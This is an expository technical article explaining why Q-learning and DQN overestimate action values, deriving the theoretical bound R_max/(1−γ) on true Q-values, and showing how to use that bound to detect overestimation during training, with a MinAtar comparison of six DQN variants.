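# Using theoretical Q-value bounds to detect overestimation in value-based reinforcement learning

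## What is a Q-value, and why do learned Q-values run too high?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An action's Q-value is how much reward will follow it. A value-based agent estimates the Q-value of each available action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate.

Learned Q-values tend to be too high. This error is hard to see in most tasks because nobody knows the true values. However, a known limit on the reward per step implies a limit on every true Q-value (the value bound), and any estimate above that limit must be wrong. Which overestimates this check can catch depends on their cause. There are at least two causes. One is taking the maximum of several noisy estimates, and another is a feedback effect in training that can inflate values even without noise.

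### Returns and Q-values

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, possibly with some randomness. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

Suppose a task has two rooms and γ = 0.9. In the first room, the agent can leave for a reward of 1 or walk on to the second room for a reward of 0. In the second room, it can open a box for a reward of 2 or leave for a reward of 0, and either choice ends the episode. Walking on and opening the box has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for leaving at once. With γ = 0.4, the same route has a return of only 0.8, so the agent does better to leave at once.

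The Q-value of an action under a policy π is the expected return from taking that action now and following π afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The Q-value of walking on is 1.8 under a policy that always opens the box and 0.9 under a policy that tosses a coin in the second room. The optimal Q-value, Q∗(s, a), is the largest that any policy achieves, which here is 1.8. An agent that has Q∗ needs no further planning, because picking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state is an optimal policy.

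### Q-learning and its deep version

The agent has to find these numbers from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each step. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). Suppose all estimates in the two-room task start at 0 and α = 0.5. When the agent opens the box, the estimate for that action moves halfway from 0 to 2 and becomes 1. The next time the agent walks on from the first room, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the estimate for walking on becomes 0.45. This target depends on the estimate for opening the box, which is still wrong. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. Over many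 repetitions, it lets the reward from the box influence the estimates in the first room.

When Q-learning stores a separate table entry for every state-action pair, its estimates converge to Q∗ under mild conditions on the step sizes and on how the agent explores (van Hasselt, *Double Q-learning*, 2010).

A table is hopeless for a video game, which has far too many states. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, puts a neural network in its place. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe the version for Atari games. The network takes the last four frames of the screen as input and outputs one Q-value per action. A replay buffer stores up to a million past transitions, and every four steps the algorithm draws a random batch of 32 from it and adjusts the network's weights θ to bring the estimates closer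 to their targets. Those targets use a second set of weights, θ⁻:

Y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a copy of the Q-network that the algorithm refreshes every 10,000 steps and keeps fixed in between. Without this delay, each update to the Q-network could immediately shift its own target.

### Too high compared with what?

A Q-value estimate can be too high relative to the optimal value, Q∗, or relative to the value of the agent's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) uses the greedy policy's value as its reference.

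An estimate can be too high by one standard but not by the other. Suppose the agent in the two-room task has wrongly learned that leaving the second room is better than opening the box, and it estimates the value of walking on at 1.5. That estimate is below the optimal value of 1.8. But the agent's greedy policy never opens the box, so the true value of walking on under that policy is 0, and the estimate is too high by 1.5.

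The greedy policy's value never exceeds the optimal value, because Q∗ is the maximum over all policies, including the greedy one. So an estimate above Q∗ is an overestimate by either standard. Measurements on trained agents usually compare estimates with the greedy policy's value, because a researcher can run that policy and add up the rewards, whereas the optimal values for an Atari game are unknown. The theory of maximisation bias mostly uses Q∗ as the standard.

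### Maximisation bias

Write the estimate for each action in some state as its true value plus an error, Q(a) = q(a) + e(a), and suppose that every error averages zero, so that no single estimate is biased. The Q-learning target uses the largest estimate, and that one is biased. Let b be the action that really is best. However the errors fall, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for b, and the estimate for b averages q(b). Hence

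E[max_a Q(a)] ≥ E[Q(b)] = q(b) = max_a q(a)

The inequality is strict whenever the errors sometimes raise another action's estimate above b's. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is −1 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Van Hasselt relates the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize.

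Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for n equally good actions with independent errors, spread uniformly between −ε and ε. The largest of n uniform draws from the interval [0, 1] averages n/(n+1). Stretching that interval to a width of 2ε and shifting it down by ε gives

E[max error] = 2ε · n/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

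The bias is 0.33ε for two actions, 0.6ε for four and 0.82ε for ten, and the Q-learning target multiplies it by γ. It is largest when all actions have the same true value, and it disappears when the best action's lead is too large for the errors to overcome. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a bias near the maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and a small one in game playing, where there are often few good moves.

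A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent and uniformly distributed. Van Hasselt and colleagues dropped both assumptions and derived a lower bound on the excess. In their theorem, m actions all have the true value V, the errors sum to zero across the actions, and the mean squared error is C > 0. The largest estimate is then at least V + √(C/(m−1)). For a root-mean-square error of 0.1 (C = 0.01), the excess is at least 0.1 with two actions, 0.058 with four and 0.033 with ten.

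To prove this by contradiction, let B = √(C/(m−1)) and suppose every error is smaller than B. Let k be the number of errors that are zero or positive, which is at most m−1. These errors add up to less than kB, and their squares to less than kB². Since all the errors sum to zero, the negative ones also add up to less than kB in size, and their squares to less than k²B². The squares of all the errors therefore total less than k(k+1)B², which is at most m(m−1)B² = mC. But by assumption they total exactly mC, which is a contradiction. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four actions attain the minimum, with C equal to 3 and an excess of 1. Only a contrived pattern like this makes the bias so low, which is why the guaranteed minimum falls as the number of actions grows, while the bias from ordinary random errors rises.

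Errors that aren't random can also cause overestimation. In another demonstration by van Hasselt and colleagues, in every state, all ten actions had the same true value. They fitted a separate polynomial for each action, using exact values at a slightly different set of states. The ten curves disagreed, and their maximum lay above the true curve almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, of degree nine instead of six, passed through all their sample points but overestimated more between them.

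Bootstrapping compounds the overestimation. Let c be the expected maximum error from Thrun and Schwartz's formula, and suppose the worst case holds at every step of a long path. One step back from the end, the estimate is too high by γc. One step further back, the excess is γc plus γ times the previous excess. Far from the end, it approaches γc/(1−γ). With four equally good actions and individual errors of at most 0.1, c is 0.06, and at γ = 0.99 the excess approaches 5.94, about sixty times the largest individual error.

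In a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, accumulated overestimation can reverse the ranking of states. True values fall with distance from the goal, while the overestimation grows. Once γ exceeds 1/(1+c), which is 0.943 in this example, the estimates rise with distance. Thrun and Schwartz expected Q-learning to fail beyond that point. They tested this on a simulated robot with five moves, a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 for a collision. Even with the best of the six function approximators they tried, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, the learned values frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more, though no true value in the task could exceed 1.

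Van Hasselt's roulette example shows that noisy payouts can inflate Q-values even when they are stored in a table rather than estimated by a neural network. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and then play again, or it can walk away with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal value of a typical bet is −$0.053, from betting once and then leaving. After 100,000 rounds in which every action was updated, the Q-learning estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67 when the step size shrank in inverse proportion to the number of updates, and between $9.58 and $9.64 when it shrank more slowly. An agent acting on either set of estimates would bet forever, a policy whose true value is roughly −$1.05. These overestimates differ from the deliberate optimism that some exploration methods apply to rarely tried actions,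 because each bet had been updated 100,000 times.

Overestimating every action's Q-value by the same amount would do no harm, because the actions would keep the same ranking. In roulette, however, the overestimation builds up on the bets, because their targets include a maximum over further bets. It doesn't affect walking away, which has a target of 0.

Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning separates choosing an action from valuing it. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on different experience. To update A, it finds the action with the highest A estimate in the next state, but uses B's estimate of that action in the target. Updates to B swap the roles. Because B is trained on different data, a lucky run of rewards that inflates A's estimate of an action does not inflate B's. The method can underestimate instead, because the action with the highest A estimate is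 sometimes not the best one, and an unbiased estimate of an inferior action's value is below the maximum on average. He and Guo point out in *Interleaved Q-Learning with Partially Coupled Training Process* that no unbiased estimator of the maximum exists without advance knowledge of the distributions. Double DQN, the deep version, avoids training a second network by using the Q-network to choose the action and the target network to value it. The target network is an old copy of the Q-network, so the two share many of their errors, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that overestimation persists.

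### Divergence without noise or reward

Maximisation bias requires at least two actions and some estimation error, but values can also inflate with one action, no noise and no reward. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives the classic example, which has two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The function approximator has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. It can therefore represent the true values exactly, with w = 0.

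Now start at w = 1 with γ = 0.9 and update only state 1, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) do in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the current estimate is 1. With a step size of 0.5, w becomes 1.4. But w also sets the estimate for state 2, which has just gone from 2 to 2.8, so the next target is 2.52 and w becomes 1.96. After twenty updates it is about 837. In general,

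Δw = α(0 + γ · 2w − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

When γ is above 1/2, the factor 2γ − 1 is positive, so every update moves w further from zero by an amount proportional to w. At γ = 0.4, the same updates shrink w towards the correct answer. When the estimates diverge, their direction depends only on the starting value of w, so they rise from w = 1 and fall equally fast from w = −1.

Enough updates to state 2 would have prevented this. The target there is 0.9 × 2w and the estimate is 2w, so each update moves w towards zero. With the step size above, an update of state 2 multiplies w by 0.8, while an update of state 1 multiplies it by 1.4. One of each still leaves w 12 percent larger. Two updates of state 2 for every update of state 1 make w shrink, and an agent that followed the transitions would visit state 2 many times for each visit to state 1. If training updates both states equally often, in small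 steps, w grows when γ is above 5/6 and shrinks when γ is below it. The threshold is the same in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version, which refits w to both targets at once by least squares, because each refit multiplies w by 1.2γ.

So the problem is how often training samples each state. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) showed that temporal-difference learning with a linear approximator converges if it samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, and can diverge if the sampling ignores those frequencies. DQN samples from a replay buffer of transitions that older policies produced, and uses them to learn about the current greedy policy. This is off-policy learning, and Sutton and Barto's textbook calls its combination with bootstrapping and function approximation the "deadly triad".

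With a target network, w still diverges in the two-state example, but more slowly, because the target stays fixed until the next copy. A more flexible approximator can help more. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable parameter u, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values rose sharply and then returned to zero. DQN's network has around 1.5 million parameters, and finding out whether its values will diverge for good or rise and then recover takes experiments, because the two-state arithmetic can't settle it.

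## How large can a true Q-value be, and what does a larger estimate prove?

Every true Q-value in a task has an upper limit set by the discount factor γ and R_max, the largest reward the agent can receive in one step. The task and the training set-up determine both, so the limit doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose first that R_max is zero or positive and that episodes have no fixed end. The return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, and none of its rewards exceeds R_max. Replacing every reward by R_max can only raise the sum, to

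S = R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …)

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = R_max and

S = R_max/(1−γ)

This is the value bound. It applies to every action in every state under every policy, including the optimal one, because a Q-value is an average of returns and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The bound holds however the environment moves from state to state. It also holds if an episode ends early, because the missing rewards count as 0, which is no more than R_max.

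For a reward ceiling of 1, the bound depends on γ as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Value bound | Steps of delay that halve a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.997 | about 333 | 231 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it is proportional to the number of steps in the last column. When γ is near 1, small changes in γ have a large effect on the bound. For example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.997 more than triples the bound.

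Some tasks reach the bound exactly. One of Chen and colleagues' examples contains a state that always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time, so its true value is 1/(1−γ). No smaller bound therefore holds for every task with the same maximum reward and discount factor. In their 2018 Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, which gives a bound of 100, but they noted that attainable values are typically much smaller. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 immediately and then on every tenth step has a return of 1/(1−0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5.

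### Episodes that end

If at most T steps remain, the series has only T terms. Subtracting γS from S now leaves R_max − γᵀR_max, so the bound becomes

R_max(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

With a reward ceiling of 1 and 100 steps left, the bound is 63.4 at γ = 0.99 and 95.2 at γ = 0.999, compared with 100 and 1,000 for episodes without a fixed end. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) gives the same bound recursively, as R_max plus γ times the bound with one fewer step left. If the agent's state includes a clock, each estimate can be compared with the bound for the time remaining. Without a clock, the bound for a full episode holds in every state, provided that training treats the time limit as the real end of the task.

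When γ = 1, R_max/(1−γ) is infinite, but if episodes last at most T steps, true Q-values still cannot exceed T × R_max. Some undiscounted tasks have no time limit and end only when the agent reaches a terminal state. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* proves that tabular Q-learning's estimates stay bounded with probability one in these tasks. This result is useful for convergence proofs, but it doesn't provide a threshold for checking an estimate.

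Many tasks give a single reward when the episode ends, such as 1 for winning a game. If that reward is R and arrives after k steps of delay, it adds γᵏR to the return, which is at most R when R is positive. The bound is then R, while the general formula would give 100R at γ = 0.99. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated robot task, for example, no true value could exceed 1, but the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. At γ = 0.98, the general formula gives a bound of 50, so it would not identify an estimate of 11 as too high.

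Other tasks give a reward of 0 on each step where the goal is met and −1 on every other step. Hiraoka (2023) used this reward in *Efficient Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with a High Replay Ratio and Regularization*, where simulated robots move objects and the goal is met whenever the object is close enough to its target. The highest conceivable return comes from a reward of 0 on every step, so the upper bound is 0. The lowest comes from −1 on every step, which gives a lower bound of −1/(1−γ), or −100 at γ = 0.99. Any positive estimate in such a task is an overestimate. An untrained network whose outputs scatter around zero will exceed the upper bound before its first update, so a small violation at the start of training doesn't indicate a problem.

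When R_max is negative, the general formula can give a bound that is too low. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step, including the one through the exit, so that R_max = −1. At γ = 0.99, the formula gives −100. But the true value of stepping through the exit is −1, so a check against −100 would flag this correct estimate as 99 too high. The error arises because the derivation assumes that rewards of −1 continue after the exit, when they are actually 0. Adding these extra rewards lowers the sum, whereas adding positive ones would raise it and leave the bound valid. If episodes can end after a single step, the correct bound is R_max itself, here −1, and −100 is right only if the episode can never end.

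One formula covers all the cases without a time limit. Let r be the largest reward on an ordinary step and g the largest reward on a step that ends the episode. An episode with k ordinary steps before its final one has a return of at most

r(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ) + γᵏg

This is a weighted average of r/(1−γ) and g, with weights 1−γᵏ and γᵏ, so it is at most max(r/(1−γ), g). For the game with a single reward for winning, r = 0 and g = 1, so the bound is 1. For the maze, r = g = −1, so the bound is −1. If reaching the exit also gave a reward of 10, the final step's reward would be −1 + 10 = 9, and the bound would be 9.

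### What an estimate above the bound proves

Let B be the bound, and suppose the agent estimates an action's value at B + d, with d positive. The optimal value Q∗ is at most B, so

(B + d) − Q∗ ≥ d

If an estimate is d above B, the upper bound on Q∗, it is at least d above Q∗. It is also at least d above the greedy policy's true value, because that value is no higher than Q∗. For example, if B = 100 and the estimate is 130, the estimate is at least 30 above both values.

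The actual error is d plus the distance from the true value up to the bound. If the optimal value in this example is 20, the estimate of 130 is 110 too high, but d is only 30. When a task's true values are far below the bound, d gives the minimum error but little information about its actual size.

A researcher can compare an estimate with B without running the greedy policy many times to get a reliable average return. The comparison takes one subtraction and involves no sampling error. It also works for states in the replay buffer that the researcher may be unable to recreate, and for actions that the current policy never takes.

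An agent whose estimates exceed the bound may still choose good actions if the errors don't change how the actions rank. An estimate below the bound can also be badly wrong, so being below it is no evidence of accuracy.

### Why a table stays inside the bound

Suppose an agent keeps its Q-values in a table and updates them by Q-learning with step sizes between 0 and 1. Let R_min be the smallest possible reward, with R_min ≤ 0 ≤ R_max. If every initial entry is between R_min/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), no update can take an entry outside that range.

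The proof is short. Write B for the upper limit, so that R_max = (1−γ)B, and suppose no entry exceeds B before an update. Then the target satisfies

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ≤ (1−γ)B + γB = B

If the action ended the episode, the target is r, which is also at most B. The update replaces the old entry with (1−α) times itself plus α times the target. This is a weighted average of two numbers that are at most B, so it is at most B too. The other entries don't change. Every entry is therefore still at most B after the update and, by induction, after every later one. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the lower limit.

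The argument holds regardless of how the agent explores or how noisy the rewards are. The transitions can come from an old replay buffer, and the targets can come from a delayed copy of the table, since its entries were inside the range when copied. However, the step size α cannot exceed 1. With α = 1.5, an entry of 0 and a target of 100 would produce a new entry of 150.

Gosavi (2006), in *Boundedness of Iterates in Q-Learning*, introduced a proof of this kind. Earlier work had established boundedness only with probability one, and by much harder arguments. Gosavi's limit is M/(1−γ), where M is the larger of the biggest reward and the biggest initial estimate. That is too loose for monitoring. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and initial entries of 50, it would permit estimates of up to 5,000. Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, tightens the same induction so that the limit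 is the larger of the biggest initial estimate and R_max/(1−γ), which is 100 in this example. (Both results use absolute values, so "biggest" refers to size regardless of sign.)

The proof requires only that the value in the target is no larger than the largest entry, so it doesn't depend on taking a maximum. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) applies the induction to a variant that replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann average, which gives more weight to actions with higher estimates. Tabular Double Q-learning also stays inside the range if both of its tables start there, because its target uses an entry from the other table.

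Maximisation bias alone therefore can't trigger the check in tabular Q-learning. In van Hasselt's roulette example, a one-dollar bet on a single number wins $35, so the value bound at γ = 0.95 is $700. Q-learning's estimates were about $22.65 although the true value of every bet was negative, and the check would miss this error because the estimates were far below the bound. Each noisy target combined a payout the wheel could produce with an estimate built from earlier payouts, so it couldn't exceed the return from winning every time.

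Someone who knew the average payouts could set a much lower bound of 0, because every bet loses money on average and walking away pays 0. The estimates of $22.65 exceed this bound, so they must be too high. But the induction doesn't apply to this bound, because Q-learning's targets contain actual payouts, which can be far above the average. The guarantee for tables therefore holds only when the bound is the largest single reward. If the bound is based on average rewards, maximisation bias alone can push estimates above it.

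Time limits create a similar exception when the table doesn't track how many steps remain. An update can then combine a reward of R_max with an estimate already at the bound for a full episode, which produces a target above that bound. Kolomeytsev's recursion keeps every entry below its own bound if the table has a separate entry for each number of remaining steps.

Maximisation bias can seriously harm learning even when no estimate exceeds the bound. Chen and colleagues analyse a state with two identical actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and carries a small risk of moving to a state from which no more reward is possible. They choose the risk so that the true value is three quarters of the bound, or 75 at γ = 0.99. A table that starts inside the range can therefore overestimate this state by at most 25. Even so, this overestimation is part of their proof that Q-learning needs about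 1/(1−γ) times as much data as the best possible method, ignoring logarithmic terms.

A table that starts above the bound can stay there for a long time. If the largest excess anywhere in the table is x, no target exceeds the bound by more than γx. After an update, an entry's excess is therefore at most

(1−α)x + αγx = (1 − α(1−γ))x

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.999, which guarantees only that the largest excess halves after about 690 updates of every entry. Entries that the agent never revisits keep their initial values. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Qu and Wierman (2020) start from an all-zero table, which avoids this problem.

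If a Q-value in a correctly implemented table exceeds the bound, either the table's initial values were too high or the bound is based on the wrong reward, discount factor or episode length. With a neural network, function approximation can also be the cause.

### How fitting errors accumulate in a network

Updating a network changes weights that many estimates share, so an estimate can end up above both its old value and its target. To see how large estimates can get, suppose that in each round of training, the target network stays fixed while the Q-network fits the targets, and that no estimate ends the round more than e above its target.

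Let x_k be the largest amount by which any estimate exceeds the bound B after round k, or 0 if none does. In the next round, no target can exceed R_max + γ(B + x_k), which equals B + γx_k. Adding the fitting error gives

x_{k+1} ≤ γx_k + e

If there is no excess at the start, repeating this k times gives

x_k ≤ e(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = e(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ)

The excess therefore cannot exceed e/(1−γ). An initial excess x₀ would add γᵏx₀, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The excess follows the same geometric series as the value bound, and a constant overshoot of e has the same effect as raising the reward ceiling from R_max to R_max + e.

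If each fit is off by at most e = 1 and γ = 0.99, estimates can exceed the value bound by up to 100, so with a bound of 100 they can reach 200. Even in the worst case, the excess takes 69 rounds to reach 50, which would be 690,000 steps if each refresh of DQN's target network counted as one round.

The network's estimates reach the limit only if it overestimates the actions that later targets use. Taking the maximum makes this more likely because it tends to select overestimated actions.

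The recursion also works with the optimal values in place of the bound. If no estimate exceeds its optimal value by more than y, then no target, averaged over the possible next states, exceeds its optimal value by more than γy. If each fit overshoots this average by at most e, estimates that start at or below the optimal values never exceed them by more than e/(1−γ). When an estimate exceeds the bound, this limit shows how large at least one fitting error must have been. Suppose B = 100, γ = 0.99 and an action's optimal value is 20. Its estimate can pass 100 only if it is more than 80 too high, so at least one fit must have overshot by more than 0.8, which is a large error in a task where no reward exceeds 1.

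In *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) prove a related result that needs no information about earlier rounds. They study soft Q-learning, which penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. Their theorem implies that if every current estimate exceeds its one-step target by at most e, no estimate exceeds the optimal value by more than e/(1−γ). This condition must hold for every state and action, including ones the agent has never tried. For large tasks, they use the extremes over a batch of data instead, which makes the result approximate.

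Overestimation accumulates less when training targets add up several real rewards before bootstrapping. With n rewards, the target multiplies the old excess by γⁿ instead of γ, so the limit becomes e/(1−γⁿ). At γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the limit is 100 for one reward, 33.7 for three and 10.5 for ten. The value bound stays the same. The gain may be smaller in practice because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, multi-step updates can be noisier, and noisier targets may increase e.

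Published results on approximate value iteration, which repeatedly fits an approximator to targets computed from the current value function, support the same conclusion. Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2017), in *Analysis of Set-Valued Stochastic Approximations*, prove that if the fitting errors are bounded, the values stay bounded with probability one and settle near the optimum, at a distance proportional to the size of the errors. Their proof allows errors that are consistently in one direction, such as overestimation. *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors* (2014) allows the error to vary by state, up to a fixed fraction of the immediate cost in that state. The values then stay bounded, although they may oscillate and need not be optimal.

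Neither result allows for errors that grow with the estimates, as they may well do in a network. Doubling all the targets in a regression doubles the differences the approximator has to reproduce, and its errors tend to double too. In a linear least-squares fit, they double exactly.

Suppose, then, that the overshoot is a fraction κ of the largest estimate, so that e = κ(B + x_k). The recursion becomes

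x_{k+1} ≤ (γ + κ)x_k + κB

If κ is less than 1−γ, the excess still has a limit, κB/(1−γ−κ). At γ = 0.99 and B = 100, this limit is 100 for an overshoot of 0.5 percent and 900 for one of 0.9 percent. If the overshoot is 1 percent or more, the excess has no limit. At 2 percent, it can grow by at least 1 percent per round and so double within 70 rounds. At γ = 0.999, an overshoot of only 0.1 percent is enough to remove the limit.

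Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example diverges in this way. Its rewards are all 0, so B = 0. Each least-squares refit multiplies the weight w by 1.2γ, which takes the estimate for state 2 from 2w to 2.4γw, although its target is 2γw. The overshoot is κ = 0.2γ as a fraction of the previous estimate, so the growth factor γ + κ is 1.2γ. At γ = 0.9, discounting removes 10 percent of the largest estimate and the overshoot adds 18 percent, so the values grow by 8 percent per round.

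## How is the check run during training, and which Q-values should it read?

To run the check, a researcher splits training into intervals, records the largest Q-value in each one and divides it by the value bound to get the normalised maximum Q. A ratio above 1 means that at least one estimate in that interval was too high. But the maximum depends on which states, actions and network the researcher includes, so two people can plot different curves for the same agent.

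### The procedure

1. Find the largest reward that a single step can contribute to a training target. If the code clips or rescales rewards, use the reward after that change. For example, an event worth 10 points has a reward of 1 if the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1.
2. Compute the value bound from this ceiling and the discount factor in the training targets. A ceiling of 1 and γ = 0.99 give 100.
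3. Keep a running maximum of the network's Q-values over each interval. Training already computes Q-values for every batch, so this costs almost nothing.
4. Divide each maximum by the bound. A maximum of 62 gives a ratio of 0.62. A maximum of 130 gives 1.3.
5. Plot the ratio against training steps with a horizontal line at 1, and plot the agent's average return on the same time axis.

Van Hasselt and colleagues plotted early Atari training in intervals of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 frames, showing the highest absolute Q-value in each interval beside the mean episode return. Longer intervals tend to have higher maxima because they contain more estimates, so runs are comparable only if their intervals are the same length.

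The recorded maximum should exclude terminal states. The target for the last action of an episode is just the final reward, so training neither uses nor corrects the network's output for the terminal state.

Absolute values are suitable when rewards range from −1 to 1, because the upper and lower bounds are then equally far from zero. When all rewards are zero or positive, the signed maximum is more suitable. An estimate of −120 is then far too low, but its absolute value would give a ratio of 1.2 and look like overestimation.

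The ratio also fails when the bound is zero or negative. With a bound of −1, an estimate of −0.5 is too high, but the ratio is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1. In such tasks, the researcher can plot the estimate minus the bound and mark the threshold at 0.

### Six agents in five small games

*Ensemble Elastic DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2025) used this check to compare its new algorithm with five others, all trained on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid.

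Their algorithm, EEDQN, combines two ideas. The first is to add up a variable number of real rewards before bootstrapping. The agent keeps adding rewards until its value estimate differs from that of the last stored state by more than a threshold, then stores the accumulated transition and starts again. The threshold is the average of past differences plus their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number.

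The second idea is to train two Q-networks. The target uses the average of their values for one-step transitions and the smaller value for multi-step transitions. Ly and colleagues chose this mixture because always taking the minimum could make the estimates too low and discourage exploration.

The other methods included ordinary DQN, Double DQN, Averaged DQN, Maxmin DQN and Elastic Step DQN. Averaged DQN uses the average of several networks' estimates, and Maxmin DQN uses the minimum. Elastic Step DQN varies the number of rewards as EEDQN does, but has only one network. The three ensemble methods (EEDQN, Averaged DQN and Maxmin DQN) each had two networks.

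Ly and colleagues trained each agent for one million steps with γ = 0.99 and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The agents made one gradient update per step on a batch of 32 transitions and refreshed their target networks every 1,000 steps. Ly and colleagues assumed a reward ceiling of 10 in Seaquest and 1 in the other games, so the value bounds were 1,000 and 100. They divided training into 100 epochs and plotted the largest absolute Q-value in each epoch as a fraction of the bound.

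EEDQN and Maxmin DQN stayed well below 1 in all five games, while each of the other four methods exceeded 1 in at least one. The scores below are average undiscounted returns over the last 100 training episodes.

| Method | Crossed 1 in any game? | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Asterix | Breakout | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | 0.7 | 34.0 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| Double DQN | Yes | 0.7 | 24.7 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
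| Averaged DQN | Yes | 3.0 | 68.6 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 28.6 |
| Elastic Step DQN | Yes | 3.2 | 68.2 | 13.7 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| Maxmin DQN | No | 27.6 | 90.2 | 3.2 | 13.5 | 39.1 |
| EEDQN | No | 10.8 | 101.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 41.3 |

The plotted curves are averages over the ten seeds, which can hide a violation. If nine seeds have a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth has a ratio of 4.5, the average is 0.9. Plotting each seed separately, or plotting the largest ratio across seeds, would show the violation.

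### Do the assumed reward ceilings hold?

None of the five games has negative rewards, so the general formula applies. The rules in MinAtar's documentation determine whether 1 and 10 are the right ceilings.

In Freeway, the player earns 1 for reaching the top of the screen and then returns to the bottom. A ceiling of 1 is correct, but the resulting bound of 100 is extremely loose. Crossing ten rows takes nine moves, and the player can move only every third frame, so successive rewards are at least 27 frames apart. The largest possible return is therefore

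1 + γ²⁷ + γ⁵⁴ + … = 1/(1−0.99²⁷) ≈ 4.2

In Freeway, an estimate of 10 would be more than twice any achievable value, but its ratio would be only 0.1. An estimate would have to be about 24 times the largest possible true value to exceed the threshold.

Asterix gives a reward of 1 for each treasure, Breakout for each brick and Space Invaders for each alien. The maximum reward per step is therefore 1 as long as no two of these events happen on the same step. Logging the largest reward seen during training can show that an assumed maximum is too low, but not that it is high enough.

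Seaquest gives 1 point for shooting an enemy. Surfacing with six rescued divers earns one point for each active cell in the oxygen bar, which has at most ten cells. If a bullet could hit an enemy on the same step as the player surfaces, the maximum reward per step would be 11 rather than 10. The bound would then be 1,100, and a ratio of 1.05 would fall to 0.95. A small violation in Seaquest would therefore be weak evidence until someone rules out that combination. A large violation would still be convincing, especially since the player has to collect more divers before earning the surfacing reward again.

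The version of the game matters too. Up to version 1.0.10, a bug made Seaquest's oxygen bar flash to full one step before the player ran out of oxygen. The same picture could then mean a full supply or imminent death, so a network whose only input is the picture has to give both situations the same values. The documentation warns that results may not be consistent before and after the fix.

### Did the agents with low ratios score better?

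In every game, the best score came from one of the two methods whose ratio stayed below 1. However, a low ratio didn't guarantee a good policy. Maxmin DQN scored only 3.2 in Asterix, less than ordinary DQN and far less than Averaged DQN's 17.7. EEDQN's lead over Averaged DQN in that game was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). EEDQN also differs from DQN in how quickly it passes rewards back to earlier states, so its higher scores can't be attributed to lower estimates alone.

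Ly and colleagues also tested a version of EEDQN that always took the minimum. It scored 34.8 in Seaquest, compared with 10.8 for the standard version, but only 2.7 in Asterix, compared with 19.5. Maxmin DQN is also strong in Seaquest and weak in Asterix, which suggests that cautious estimates help in the first game and hurt in the second.

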